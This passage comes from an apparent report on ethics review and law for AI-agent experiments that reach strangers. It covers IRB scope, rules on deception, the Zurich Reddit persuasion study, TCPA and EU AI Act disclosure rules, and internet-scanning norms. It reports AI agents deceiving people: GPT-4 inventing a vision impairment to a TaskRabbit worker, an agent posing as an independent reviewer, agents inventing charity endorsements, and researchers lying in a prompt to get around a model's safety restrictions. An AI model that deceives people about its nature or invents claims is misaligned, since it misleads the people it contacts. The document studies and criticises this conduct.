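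SACHRP acknowledged the worry about "mission creep", in which boards become responsible for every ethical matter, but did not think this worry justified ignoring bystanders. It observed that many boards already consider bystanders and that the regulations do not forbid doing so. The bioethicist David Resnik feared that if boards refused, the task would pass to lawyers and risk managers, who might block important research to protect the institution.

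Boards also have limited authority. Nelson noted that more than half of his examples would not count as human-subjects research, so boards would never see them. SACHRP's advice does not cover such studies either, because the committee was asked only about studies with human subjects. A board that followed the advice would consider the partners of volunteers in a vaccine trial, but would not hear about an agent experiment if the researchers thought it had no human subjects. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, thought boards should deal with risks linked to a study's participants, but was less sure about studies without participants.

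Resnik would limit the duty to identifiable third parties, including organisations. That would cover Heifer International, which the Common Rule leaves out. But researchers cannot always identify in advance the people an agent will affect. Shah and Donn Colby, a physician who works on HIV trials, objected to the same limit in medicine because participants may infect partners the researchers do not know.

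Universities already have committees that can review research without human subjects. SACHRP gives the example of institutional biosafety committees, which review work with recombinant DNA and hazardous biological agents and consider the safety of workers, the public and the environment. Their jurisdiction depends on what researchers handle. An access trigger could work in much the same way, requiring review when an AI agent has, for example, a live email account or an open network connection. The experiments could also go to a specialist committee, which would answer Hausman's worry about overloading IRBs but would require universities to find people who understand AI agents.

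## Deceiving strangers in agent experiments

Any committee that reviewed agent experiments would have to decide when researchers may deceive strangers. The existing rules assume that a researcher plans the deception, as when a psychologist tells volunteers that a memory test measures their reading speed. Agents make two other situations common. Researchers might let a message go out without disclosing that a machine wrote it, or the agent might lie without being told to, as Mythos 5 did when it posed as an independent reviewer in AISI's test.

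### Rules for planned deception

A US researcher who wants to deceive subjects usually asks an IRB to waive or alter the requirement for informed consent. Section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule, which institutions such as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College set out for their own researchers, allows this only if the board finds and documents that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
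2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
3. if it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use that information in a form that hides people's identities;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

A study that sent strangers thank-you notes would probably satisfy the conditions on risk and welfare, but practicability, which the rule does not define, would be harder to show. A researcher would struggle to argue that a study is impracticable without secrecy if a similar one has worked openly, and the Village's email to Pike disclosed that an AI system had sent it. Informing people afterwards would be easier than it was for Encore's creators, who did not know who their visitors were. An agent's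 mailbox holds the address of everyone it wrote to, but not of people who only read its public posts or installed its software.

The final rule *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017) introduced an exemption, section 46.104(d)(3), that lets researchers proceed without a waiver. It covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect, and should not offend or embarrass subjects. Subjects must also agree in advance to any deception about the nature or purposes of the research, so the exemption can cover deceptive studies of recruited volunteers but not of strangers. This gives researchers a good reason to test agents on volunteers first.

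Psychologists have further duties under their professional codes. The American Psychological Association's code permits deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Psychologists must debrief participants by explaining the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and must let them withdraw their data. The British Psychological Society's code treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to object, or to be uncomfortable or angry, when they learn of it. Neither code binds the computer scientists who run most agent experiments.

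These rules fit badly when an agent lies on its own. To get a waiver, a researcher has to describe the deception and explain why the study needs it, which is impossible for a lie nobody planned. AISI's staff could truthfully have answered "no" to a form that asked whether their study involved deception. The American code's duty to explain applies to deception that is an integral part of the design, which Mythos 5's false identities were not. AISI did contact the GitHub users its agents had dealt with, which had much the same effect as debriefing, but it did so in response to a security incident.

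Researchers may also not see it as deception to leave out that the sender is a machine, since the message need not contain a false statement. The Common Rule does not mention this case. A board could decide that using a machine is part of the "nature" of the research, but only if it knew about the machine. Reviewers would learn more by asking what the agent will answer if a stranger asks whether it is human, and who will correct a false answer.

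### The experiment on r/changemyview

In April 2025, members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview learned that they had been debating with software for several months. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich used these deltas to measure persuasion.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned summary, describes three ways of generating comments. In the first, a language model saw only the post it was answering. The second used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In the third, a separate model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the reply could appeal to them personally. The AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Personalised comments succeeded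 about 18 percent of the time and generic ones about 17 percent, so profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, added almost nothing to the success rate.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the experiment involved more than a thousand comments. According to Alpert and Adams's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (2025), the comments came from 34 accounts, 21 of which Reddit had removed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the identities the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

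The researchers said they had written none of the comments but had read every one to make sure it was not harmful, so a person approved each invented life story. Even if the models thought up the identities, the researchers became responsible for the lies when they approved them. An operator who approved a false email in a tool like AI Village's would also be responsible, so requiring a human to check each message prevents deception only if that person is willing to stop it.

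The researchers also lied to a model, telling it in their profiling prompt that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams believe this was meant to get around the models' safety restrictions. Like the mistaken claim in Anthropic's prompts that Claude was offline, the lie removed a reason for the model to hold back.

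Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one had gone to an ethics committee. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went against the last recommendation by posting AI-generated comments, which the forum banned. They could do so because the committee's opinions were not binding. Alpert and Adams add that the committee had considered arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised replies without consulting it again. Under the Common Rule, they would have needed approval for that change.

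The researchers told the volunteer moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the two sides argued for more than a month before users found out, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. The moderators published what they knew on 26 April. They had already complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but replied that it had no authority to block publication, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the value of the findings.

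That position changed after the experiment drew publicity. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" and called the experiment improper and highly unethical. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised an investigation and a stricter review process, in which the committee would consult online communities before experiments on them. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, refined its tools for detecting similar activity. The university has not named the researchers.

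It is debatable whether the risk was minimal. Most people in the forum expect strangers to try to change their minds, and some of those strangers probably lie. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers defended the project by saying it could help communities protect themselves from malicious uses of AI. But Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, denied that manipulating people without their consent was low risk and considered the study one of the worst ethical violations she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the forum, because its members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. The loss of trust would not count under the Common Rule, and neither would the damage to Heifer's reputation.

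The duty to inform people afterwards is easier to assess, because the researchers told only the moderators, who had to tell everyone else. Someone who had confided in a supposed fellow rape victim could learn of the deception only by reading the moderators' post. Alpert and Adams also reject the researchers' defence that their study had no precedent. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research lists several guides to research on Reddit, including general guidelines from the Association of Internet Researchers.

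### Invented senders and alarmed recipients

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands used a simpler deception to study how websites handle privacy requests. They emailed websites to ask how the sites would respond if someone asked to see their own personal data, a right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021) explains that an automated system chose the address for each website. The project used no AI agents, but like them it sent many emails to people no researcher had individually chosen.

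The senders were fictional members of the public. The emails did not mention Princeton or research, according to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, and some recipients thought they were about to face a regulator or a lawsuit. The recipients included non-profits and bloggers, who are less likely than large companies to have a lawyer at hand. Some emails cited the law and the deadline for a reply, though the writer had not requested any data.

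Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, stopped it that December and took responsibility. In an apology quoted in the newsletter MidRange, he wrote that he had read every message sent to the team and was dismayed that the study's emails "came across as security risks or legal threats". The team asked recipients to disregard the emails and promised to delete all replies by 31 December 2021.

The team had applied to Princeton's IRB, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects because it concerned websites' practices. The board had reached the same conclusion about Encore in 2015. The decision is harder to accept here, because the researchers wrote directly to people under false names and planned to analyse their answers. The owner of a personal blog is also responsible for its practices, so a question about those practices is hard to separate from a question about the owner.

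Much of the alarm came from the legal wording, which the team could have changed while keeping the false names. A reviewer who read the template from a blogger's point of view might have seen the problem in a few minutes. If an agent writes each email itself, there is no template to review, so reviewers would have to read a sample of its drafts. They would still not know how it might escalate when someone did not reply.

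The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggested in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the study may also have made it harder for ordinary people to use their rights. Presumably, website owners now have a reason to suspect that a request is fake. Agents that write to strangers could have a similar effect on genuine job applicants, customers or contributors to software projects, whom a board would not think of as part of the study.

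### Agents that recruit people

The best-known case of an AI model lying to a worker dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs marketplace, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason aloud, and it said in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

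Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, but it had no working browser, so one of the testers carried out its commands on the website and could have stopped the lie. Stopping it would have kept the testers from learning part of what they wanted to know, which was whether the model could get past such obstacles. However, they could have told the worker the truth once the task was over without affecting the result.

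By 2026, agents were recruiting people for real jobs. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, advertised on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews, according to Good Morning America. It offered some of them a job after about three minutes and turned down others with very good CVs. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Luna had earlier hired gig workers and painters to fit out the shop.

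Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna did not say at the start of conversations that it was an AI. It told candidates only when pressed, for instance when one asked it to turn on its camera. It did the same with suppliers when asking for prints or catering. But its press release to local media announced that an AI ran the shop. Luna thus disclosed that it was an AI more readily when this would attract attention than when it might put someone off.

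Luna was more honest than GPT-4, since it did not deny being a machine when people asked. But applicants who didn't ask spent time on an interview without knowing that a machine was judging them. Luna initially chose not to tell them, but once Andon Labs' founders noticed and let this continue, it became their decision too, whatever they had originally planned.

The omission may matter more in a job offer than in an unsolicited email, because people make plans around an offer. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. The worker's record would probably have worried a human manager too, but an applicant might reasonably want to know before accepting a job that the manager can forget its own rules.

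The employees now know that an AI manages them, and the shop is still running. In December, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) broadcast interviews with them about the dismissal. Andon Labs could have disclosed the AI manager in the job advertisement. Some people might not have applied, but how many refuse to work for an AI is one of the more useful things such an experiment could measure, and concealing the AI prevents that measurement.

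### Whether disclosure would spoil the result

Researchers usually defend secrecy by arguing that people behave differently when they know the truth. The Zurich researchers said that disclosure would have made their study "unfeasible", and Kangjie Lu's group gave the Linux developers a similar explanation. The argument has some force when researchers want to know how people react to what they believe is another person. Someone running a covert propaganda campaign would not label its comments as AI-generated, so a test with labelled comments might underestimate the danger.

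PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment that tested part of this argument. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory, or another belief most experts would reject. They then discussed it for two rounds with GPT-4o, which argued against them. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert. Participants' confidence in the belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

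Disclosure would not have spoiled that study, but its participants had signed up for a conversation, whereas a Reddit user can skip a comment labeled as AI. An earlier paper in *Science* on the same method is also in dispute. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers found inconsistencies between their manuscript and their analysis. The journal is evaluating their corrected results, which match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size.

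Two large studies of political persuasion also used recruited participants. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that chatbots changed people's views of candidates and policies mainly by supplying large amounts of information, some of it fabricated, and not by tailoring their arguments to each person. This agrees with the small effect of personalisation in the Zurich experiment. Volunteers may therefore hear falsehoods that no researcher wrote, and researchers need to correct those falsehoods during debriefing even if they planned no deception.

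The conspiracy experiment deceived some people by attributing a machine's words to an expert, but they had all agreed to take part in a study. Researchers who want to study undisclosed bots could use more deception than this and still qualify for the Common Rule's exemption. They could recruit people for a debate forum, warn them that the researchers might mislead them about who was posting, and debrief them at the end. The warning would make some participants suspicious, so the results would probably underestimate what covert bots can do.

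OpenAI avoided the problem by testing its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview and asking recruited testers to judge the replies. This could not show whether the original posters would have changed their minds, but the Zurich design did not measure that reliably either. Alpert and Adams point out that Reddit has so much AI-generated content that some of the accounts the Zurich researchers persuaded may have been bots.

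The moderators listed earlier studies that the forum had taken part in and said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting each user, and agreed with them on which personas to avoid and when to tell members about the experiment. The moderators might well have refused, which would have ruled out this forum but would not have shown that the research was impossible elsewhere.

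Secrecy is hardest to justify when researchers want to know what an agent can do. The volunteers in *Agents of Chaos* knew they were dealing with agents, and the experiment still exposed serious security failures. The Village's organisers also learned how Pike felt about the email despite the disclosure. The email was still unwelcome, because Pike had never agreed to receive it.

Researchers who decide to disclose also have to make sure the agent does so. Relying on the prompt is less safe than having the mail software add the notice and a contact person's name to every message after the agent has written it. In a live phone call, the software can play the notice before the agent starts speaking, but researchers will only know whether the agent later denies it if they monitor the call.

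## Laws on automated calls, messages and undisclosed bots

A researcher who lets an agent contact strangers without telling them it is a machine may be breaking the law, regardless of what an ethics committee decides. Some laws require a caller to get consent first, or a bot to identify itself. These laws can apply to companies and non-profits as well as universities, whether or not the stranger counts as a human subject. But legislators wrote most of them to stop advertising, fraud and election deception, so they don't cover much of what research agents do.

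### Telephone calls and texts

The strictest of these laws in the United States is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which Congress passed in 1991 to curb automated calls. It applies to anyone in the country and to anyone abroad who calls someone there. Its official text on govinfo prohibits calling certain kinds of number with an automatic dialling system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior express consent, except in an emergency.

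On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024). A few weeks earlier, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received a call that imitated President Biden. Calls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as recorded messages, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although the FCC's news release said it was making AI voices in robocalls illegal.

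The TCPA's restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices apply even if a live operator controls the voice so that the operator seems to be speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A researcher who listens to an agent's calls, ready to take over, would presumably also need the consent of the people called.

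The Supreme Court has since reduced the ruling's authority by holding, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), that district judges hearing TCPA lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge could now decide that a conversational AI voice is not "artificial", though that would be hard to reconcile with the word's ordinary meaning.

Whether a call needs consent depends mainly on the line it reaches. Calls to mobile phones and home landlines need consent, but the FCC exempts non-commercial callers who ring the same home landline no more than three times in 30 days and stop when asked. The Act does not require consent for an artificial voice on an ordinary office landline, but it protects emergency lines, including those of hospitals and doctors' offices.

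The Act's consent rule for artificial voices on mobile phones covers "any call", so researchers are not exempt just because they are not selling anything. The Act leaves tax-exempt non-profits out of its definition of telephone solicitation, as the copy on CustomsMobile shows, which frees them from the do-not-call rules but not from the consent rule. On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let callers use AI voices without consent for non-commercial political calls to mobile phones. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes this as a request for a waiver and an exemption, which the group would not need if non-commercial calls were already free of the rule.

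*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports the group's argument that pollsters would reach more voters and get more accurate results. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters. The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Even if the FCC grants it, a university calling about something other than politics would not benefit.

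The TCPA may not apply to some public universities. In 2020 the FCC decided that state governments are not "persons" under the TCPA when they make calls on official business, but that their contractors are. A state university could argue that its research calls are official business, but a private university or a non-profit such as Sage could not use this argument.

The TCPA rules also require every artificial-voice message to identify the entity responsible for the call, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains. But an agent can give a university's name without saying that it is software. The FCC (2024) proposed to define AI-generated calls and add rules for them, including a notice at the start of the call, but it appears not to have adopted a final rule.

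A newer rule lets callers limit how people can refuse further calls. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the draft of an order that the agency adopted that autumn, defines an informational robocall as one with no advertising or telemarketing, which would include most research calls. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* reports that from 25 November 2026 callers may choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, such as pressing a key or visiting a website, if they announce it clearly, and may disregard requests made in any other way. A person could therefore tell an agent not to call again, and the agent could understand the request, but this rule would not require the researchers to comply.

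Text messages are easier to send lawfully. The FCC treats a text as a call, but a text has no voice, so it needs consent under this part of the Act only if an automatic dialling system sends it. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that looks up a charity's number and texts it would usually fall outside this definition. The FCC is considering a petition from Joe Shields that asks it to classify systems as automatic diallers when a person does nothing but click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. The outcome could affect experiments in which a person approves an agent's texts in bulk.

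Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per call without proving any loss, and a court can triple that amount if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. Recipients therefore have far more leverage than under research ethics rules, which give bystanders no right to compensation.

### Marketing email

No US federal law requires consent for email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets anyone send unsolicited commercial messages as long as they use accurate sender details and subject lines, identify the message as an advertisement, include a postal address and honour opt-out requests within ten business days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each email. State attorneys general and internet providers can also sue, but ordinary recipients generally cannot.

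These duties apply only to messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The Act has no general exemption for non-profits, so a university selling conference tickets has to comply. But a thank-you note, a survey or an attempt to interest a charity in a free tool is probably not commercial. The email to Rob Pike would therefore have been lawful under CAN-SPAM even without a notice that a machine wrote it, and the agent would not have had to stop emailing Pike if he had asked.

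CAN-SPAM also increases the penalties for some methods of finding addresses, including automated guessing that combines names, letters and numbers. If AI Village's agents had been advertising the Village's merchandise when they made up addresses, the guessing could have increased any penalty the organisers faced. Because the agents were promoting a free benefits tool, it probably had no legal consequence, though the burden on strangers would have been the same either way.

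The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 prohibit marketing email to individuals who have not agreed to it, with an exception for existing customers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds an exception for charities' supporters. Companies and other incorporated bodies do not have this protection, but unincorporated groups count as individuals, so a village charity run by a committee may have more protection than a large incorporated one. The 2025 Act also raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

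The British regulator counts promoting a non-profit's aims as marketing, but not genuine research. The marketing rules would therefore not cover a survey about what software a charity uses, but they might cover an email urging the charity to adopt a free tool. An agent that writes its own messages can switch from research to marketing without its researchers noticing.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for marketing to natural persons by email or automated calling system, and leaves the protection of companies and other organisations to national law. Germany requires prior consent for advertising emails even between businesses. Because national rules differ, a researcher cannot put a single rule for "Europe" in an agent's prompt.

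### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

California passed the best-known American bot law in 2018. It forbids using a bot online to deceive a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law sets no penalty, but the state can enforce it through its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

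This California law would probably have allowed the Zurich researchers' software to pose as people on Reddit, because its comments were not selling anything or asking for votes. The law also requires an intent to mislead. If an agent claims to be human when its researchers never wanted it to, the state would struggle to prove that anyone intended the deception.

More recent state laws also mostly protect consumers. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when someone clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law forbids using a chatbot in trade or commerce in a way that might make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. Maine's test is stricter than California's because it does not depend on intent, but it may not cover a university agent that asks a charity for information, since the agent would probably not be engaged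 in trade.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much broader. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that the only extra time the regulation gave under Article 50 was for older systems to start marking their output as AI-generated, with a deadline of 2 December 2026.

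Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that manages correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission recognises that a provider often cannot predict whom an agent will contact. In that case, the provider must design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, including someone who works for an organisation. This comes close to a rule based on access, because it depends on whom the agent could contact, even if no contact is planned.

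In the Commission's examples, an agent's email could carry a label at the top, and a telephone agent could announce at the start of the call that it is AI. A vague word like "assistant" is not enough on its own, nor is a notice in the terms and conditions. The agent must also answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI. Luna tells job candidates only when pressed, which would not satisfy these guidelines if it were hiring in the EU.

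Human review can remove the duty, but only if a person properly checks each message and sends it as the main correspondent. The European Commission warns that the possibility of human intervention is not enough. On this reading, an operator who glances at a queue and clicks "approve" would still have to make sure the agent's messages carry a label.

The maximum fine for violating Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

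The Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell a talking AI system from a human, where researchers need not tell participants that they are speaking to a machine. The exclusion therefore covers the sort of deception that ethics committees worry about most.

The Act's research exclusion would not cover a general commercial agent that a team connects to a mailbox, because the agent was not developed specifically for research. Its provider would still have to build in disclosure. A team also loses the exclusion if it uses its agent for something else, such as fundraising or entertaining the public. The Act separately excludes testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

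### Three hundred emails and fifty calls

Suppose a private American university gives an agent an email account, a phone line with a synthetic voice, and the goal of getting charities to use a free tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The agent emails 300 charities, most in the United States and some in Britain and Germany. It then phones 50 that have not replied. AI Village's agents ran the email part of a campaign like this in 2025.

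| Step | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing a charity about the tool | Lawful without consent | Lawful to incorporated charities; others may have to consent first | Needs consent if the message counts as advertising |
| Calling an office landline | Lawful without consent if the agent names the university | Needs consent if the call is promotional | Needs consent if the call is promotional |
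| Calling a volunteer's home landline | Lawful without consent up to three times in 30 days | Needs consent if the call is promotional | Needs consent if the call is promotional |
| Calling a mobile phone | Needs consent | Needs consent if the call is promotional | Needs consent if the call is promotional |
| Not disclosing that the agent is a machine | Probably lawful | No general rule against it | Unclear |

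In the United States, the calls are legally riskier than the emails because small charities often list a volunteer's mobile number. If ten of the 50 numbers belong to mobile phones, the university could owe $5,000, or $15,000 if a court finds that it acted knowingly. The university might argue that a charity consents to calls by publishing a number. The FCC has long accepted that people who give out their number invite calls, but someone who puts a number on a website for families in need may not have invited automated research calls.

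An IRB cannot solve this problem, because waiving informed consent under the Common Rule has no effect on consent under the TCPA. Researchers with a valid approval letter could still owe $500 for every call. Conversely, they could comply fully with CAN-SPAM when emailing all 300 charities while the agent invented endorsements, as the Village's agents did with Heifer International.

In Britain and Germany, whether a message counts as marketing depends on what the agent writes or says. If the agent only asks how charities check eligibility for benefits, it is probably doing research. If it urges them to adopt the tool, it is probably marketing under the British regulator's broad interpretation, and possibly under German law. The agent may send marketing even if the researchers' plan describes only research questions. Sample drafts might not reveal this, since the Village's agents changed their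 claims only after several emails.

The last row is unclear for Germany because the university built the agent for a study but also wants charities to use a real tool. If the tool exists only for the study, the research exclusion may apply, in which case the agent need not disclose that it is an AI. If the university hopes to keep the tool running afterwards, research is no longer the sole purpose, and the agent must disclose it. The Act applies even though the university is in America, because it covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU. The European Commission makes an exception for unforeseeable use, but it is foreseeable that an agent given a general instruction to contact charities might pick German ones.

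The researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by disclosing the AI in every email and call, and by phoning only charities that had agreed by email to a call from an AI system. They would reach fewer charities by phone, but they could still use the emails to test whether the agent can persuade a stranger.

### Who answers for an agent's message

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. The people or organisations that used it are usually responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered the company to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also fit a case in which a university's agent promised to pay a stranger for taking part in a study.

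Whoever makes a call is responsible for it, and the TCPA's basic $500 penalty does not depend on intent. A university therefore could not defend itself by showing that it had told the agent to use email only. It could argue that it did not act knowingly, which would protect it from triple damages, but that argument would be weaker after the first complaint.

After the fake Biden call, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned it, $6 million for disguising the caller's number. The telephone company that carried the call agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC did not penalize the developer of the voice-cloning software. A research team that uses a commercial model is in much the same position as Kramer because it chose the goal and supplied the telephone line, though its aims are better. The people who blamed Anthropic for the email to Pike were therefore probably wrong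 in law as well as in fact.

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the duty to make an agent identify itself as an AI falls on the provider, meaning whoever developed the system and put it on the market or into service under its own name. A university that builds its own agent is the provider. If it uses another company's agent unchanged, it is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and this duty stays with the company. A university also becomes a provider if it substantially changes a commercial system and runs it under its own name. The European Commission gives retraining as an example of such a change, but does not make clear whether writing a prompt that tells the agent to hide that it is an AI would also count.

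Individual researchers have some protection. The Commission treats the organisation as the deployer when employees act under its instructions, and the organisation remains responsible when it uses contractors who work under its control. US employers are also generally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work. A student who runs an agent from a personal account without a supervisor's knowledge may be solely responsible.

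These laws do not guarantee compensation for an injured outsider. Heifer lost control over how its name was used when the Village's agents falsely claimed that the charity was using their tool, but saying that a charity has adopted harmless software is not obviously defamatory, even if it is false. Programmers who spent time dealing with Mythos 5's false identities during AISI's test would have trouble putting a price on that time. A court can usually award damages only for a kind of loss the law already recognises, while an ethics reviewer can ask researchers to prevent smaller harms that nobody would sue over.

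### Why compliance does not replace review

These laws have advantages over research ethics rules. They cover privately funded projects, protect people whom an ethics board would not count as research subjects, and carry penalties that a university's lawyers will take seriously. Yet AI Village's Christmas emails, the Zurich experiment and the Princeton privacy study all upset people they reached, and probably none broke the marketing or bot-disclosure laws that applied at the time.

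Nobody checks whether an experiment complies with these laws before it begins. Researchers decide for themselves whether an email is commercial, whether a number belongs to a mobile phone and whether the EU's research exclusion applies. A regulator or court may later correct their mistakes, but usually only if a recipient complains. Disclosure rules are the hardest to enforce because people who never learn that the caller was a machine have no reason to complain.

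The EU exclusion leaves research ethics standards in force, so the Commission can reasonably expect an ethics committee to protect participants in a study that conceals its use of AI. But a committee may decide that the project has no human subjects, as the American boards did with Encore and the Princeton study. The people the agent contacts would then get neither the disclosure that the AI Act normally requires nor a review of the researchers' reasons for withholding it.

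The TCPA's rule for mobile phones is a better model for review than the laws that depend on a message's purpose. Before the experiment, a researcher can find out whether an agent has a synthetic voice and which of the numbers it can call are mobile, and can restrict its calls to numbers whose owners have consented. The purpose of an email is not settled until the agent writes it. A committee could ask for the list of permitted numbers for calls, and for a limit on how many strangers the agent may email before a person reads what it has sent.

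## Identification and opt-out rules from internet-wide scanning

Laws on calls and email don't restrict most research messages, and as Encore showed, a review board may decline to consider a project that uses strangers' computers. Researchers who scan the whole internet have worked with the same gap in oversight for more than a decade. Instead of getting consent from the owners of the billions of machines they probe, they identify themselves, explain the study and stop when someone asks. An agent's operators could do the same, though these rules suit probing machines better than emailing people.

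### Why scanners do not ask first

An internet-wide scan sends a small packet of data to every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, to see which machines answer. It might check, for example, which addresses run a web server. Some early scans took about three months. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) introduced ZMap, a free program that could finish a scan in under 45 minutes on one ordinary server. In February 2013 they used it to find 3.4 million devices that an attacker could have infected with a single packet.

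Nobody could ask the owners of more than three billion addresses for permission. One of the 16 measurement researchers interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (Amin, Athar and colleagues, 2025) said that asking only the people who run the networks would take years, because there are about 60,000 of them. Websites can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but individual machines had no equivalent. The ZMap team concluded that researchers who scanned could at most limit the harm and let people opt out.

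This conclusion depends on each probe doing very little. If probes regularly broke the machines they reached, being unable to ask permission would be a reason not to scan.

### The ZMap practices

Two of the seven practices the ZMap team recommended concern the researchers' own institution. Researchers should coordinate with local network staff and check that the scan will not overwhelm the local network or its internet provider. Staff need to know about the scan beforehand because they also receive complaints about it. Some replies to the team's scans went to the University of Michigan's help desk, its chief security officer and a departmental administrator.

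Researchers should also make clear who is scanning and why. An operator who notices an odd packet can use reverse DNS to look up the name attached to the address it came from. The Michigan team gave its machines names beginning with "researchscan" and put a web page on each. On these pages, the team explained that it was not singling out any network or trying to get into private systems, and gave an email address for opting out. Researchers should make opting out simple and act on requests promptly.

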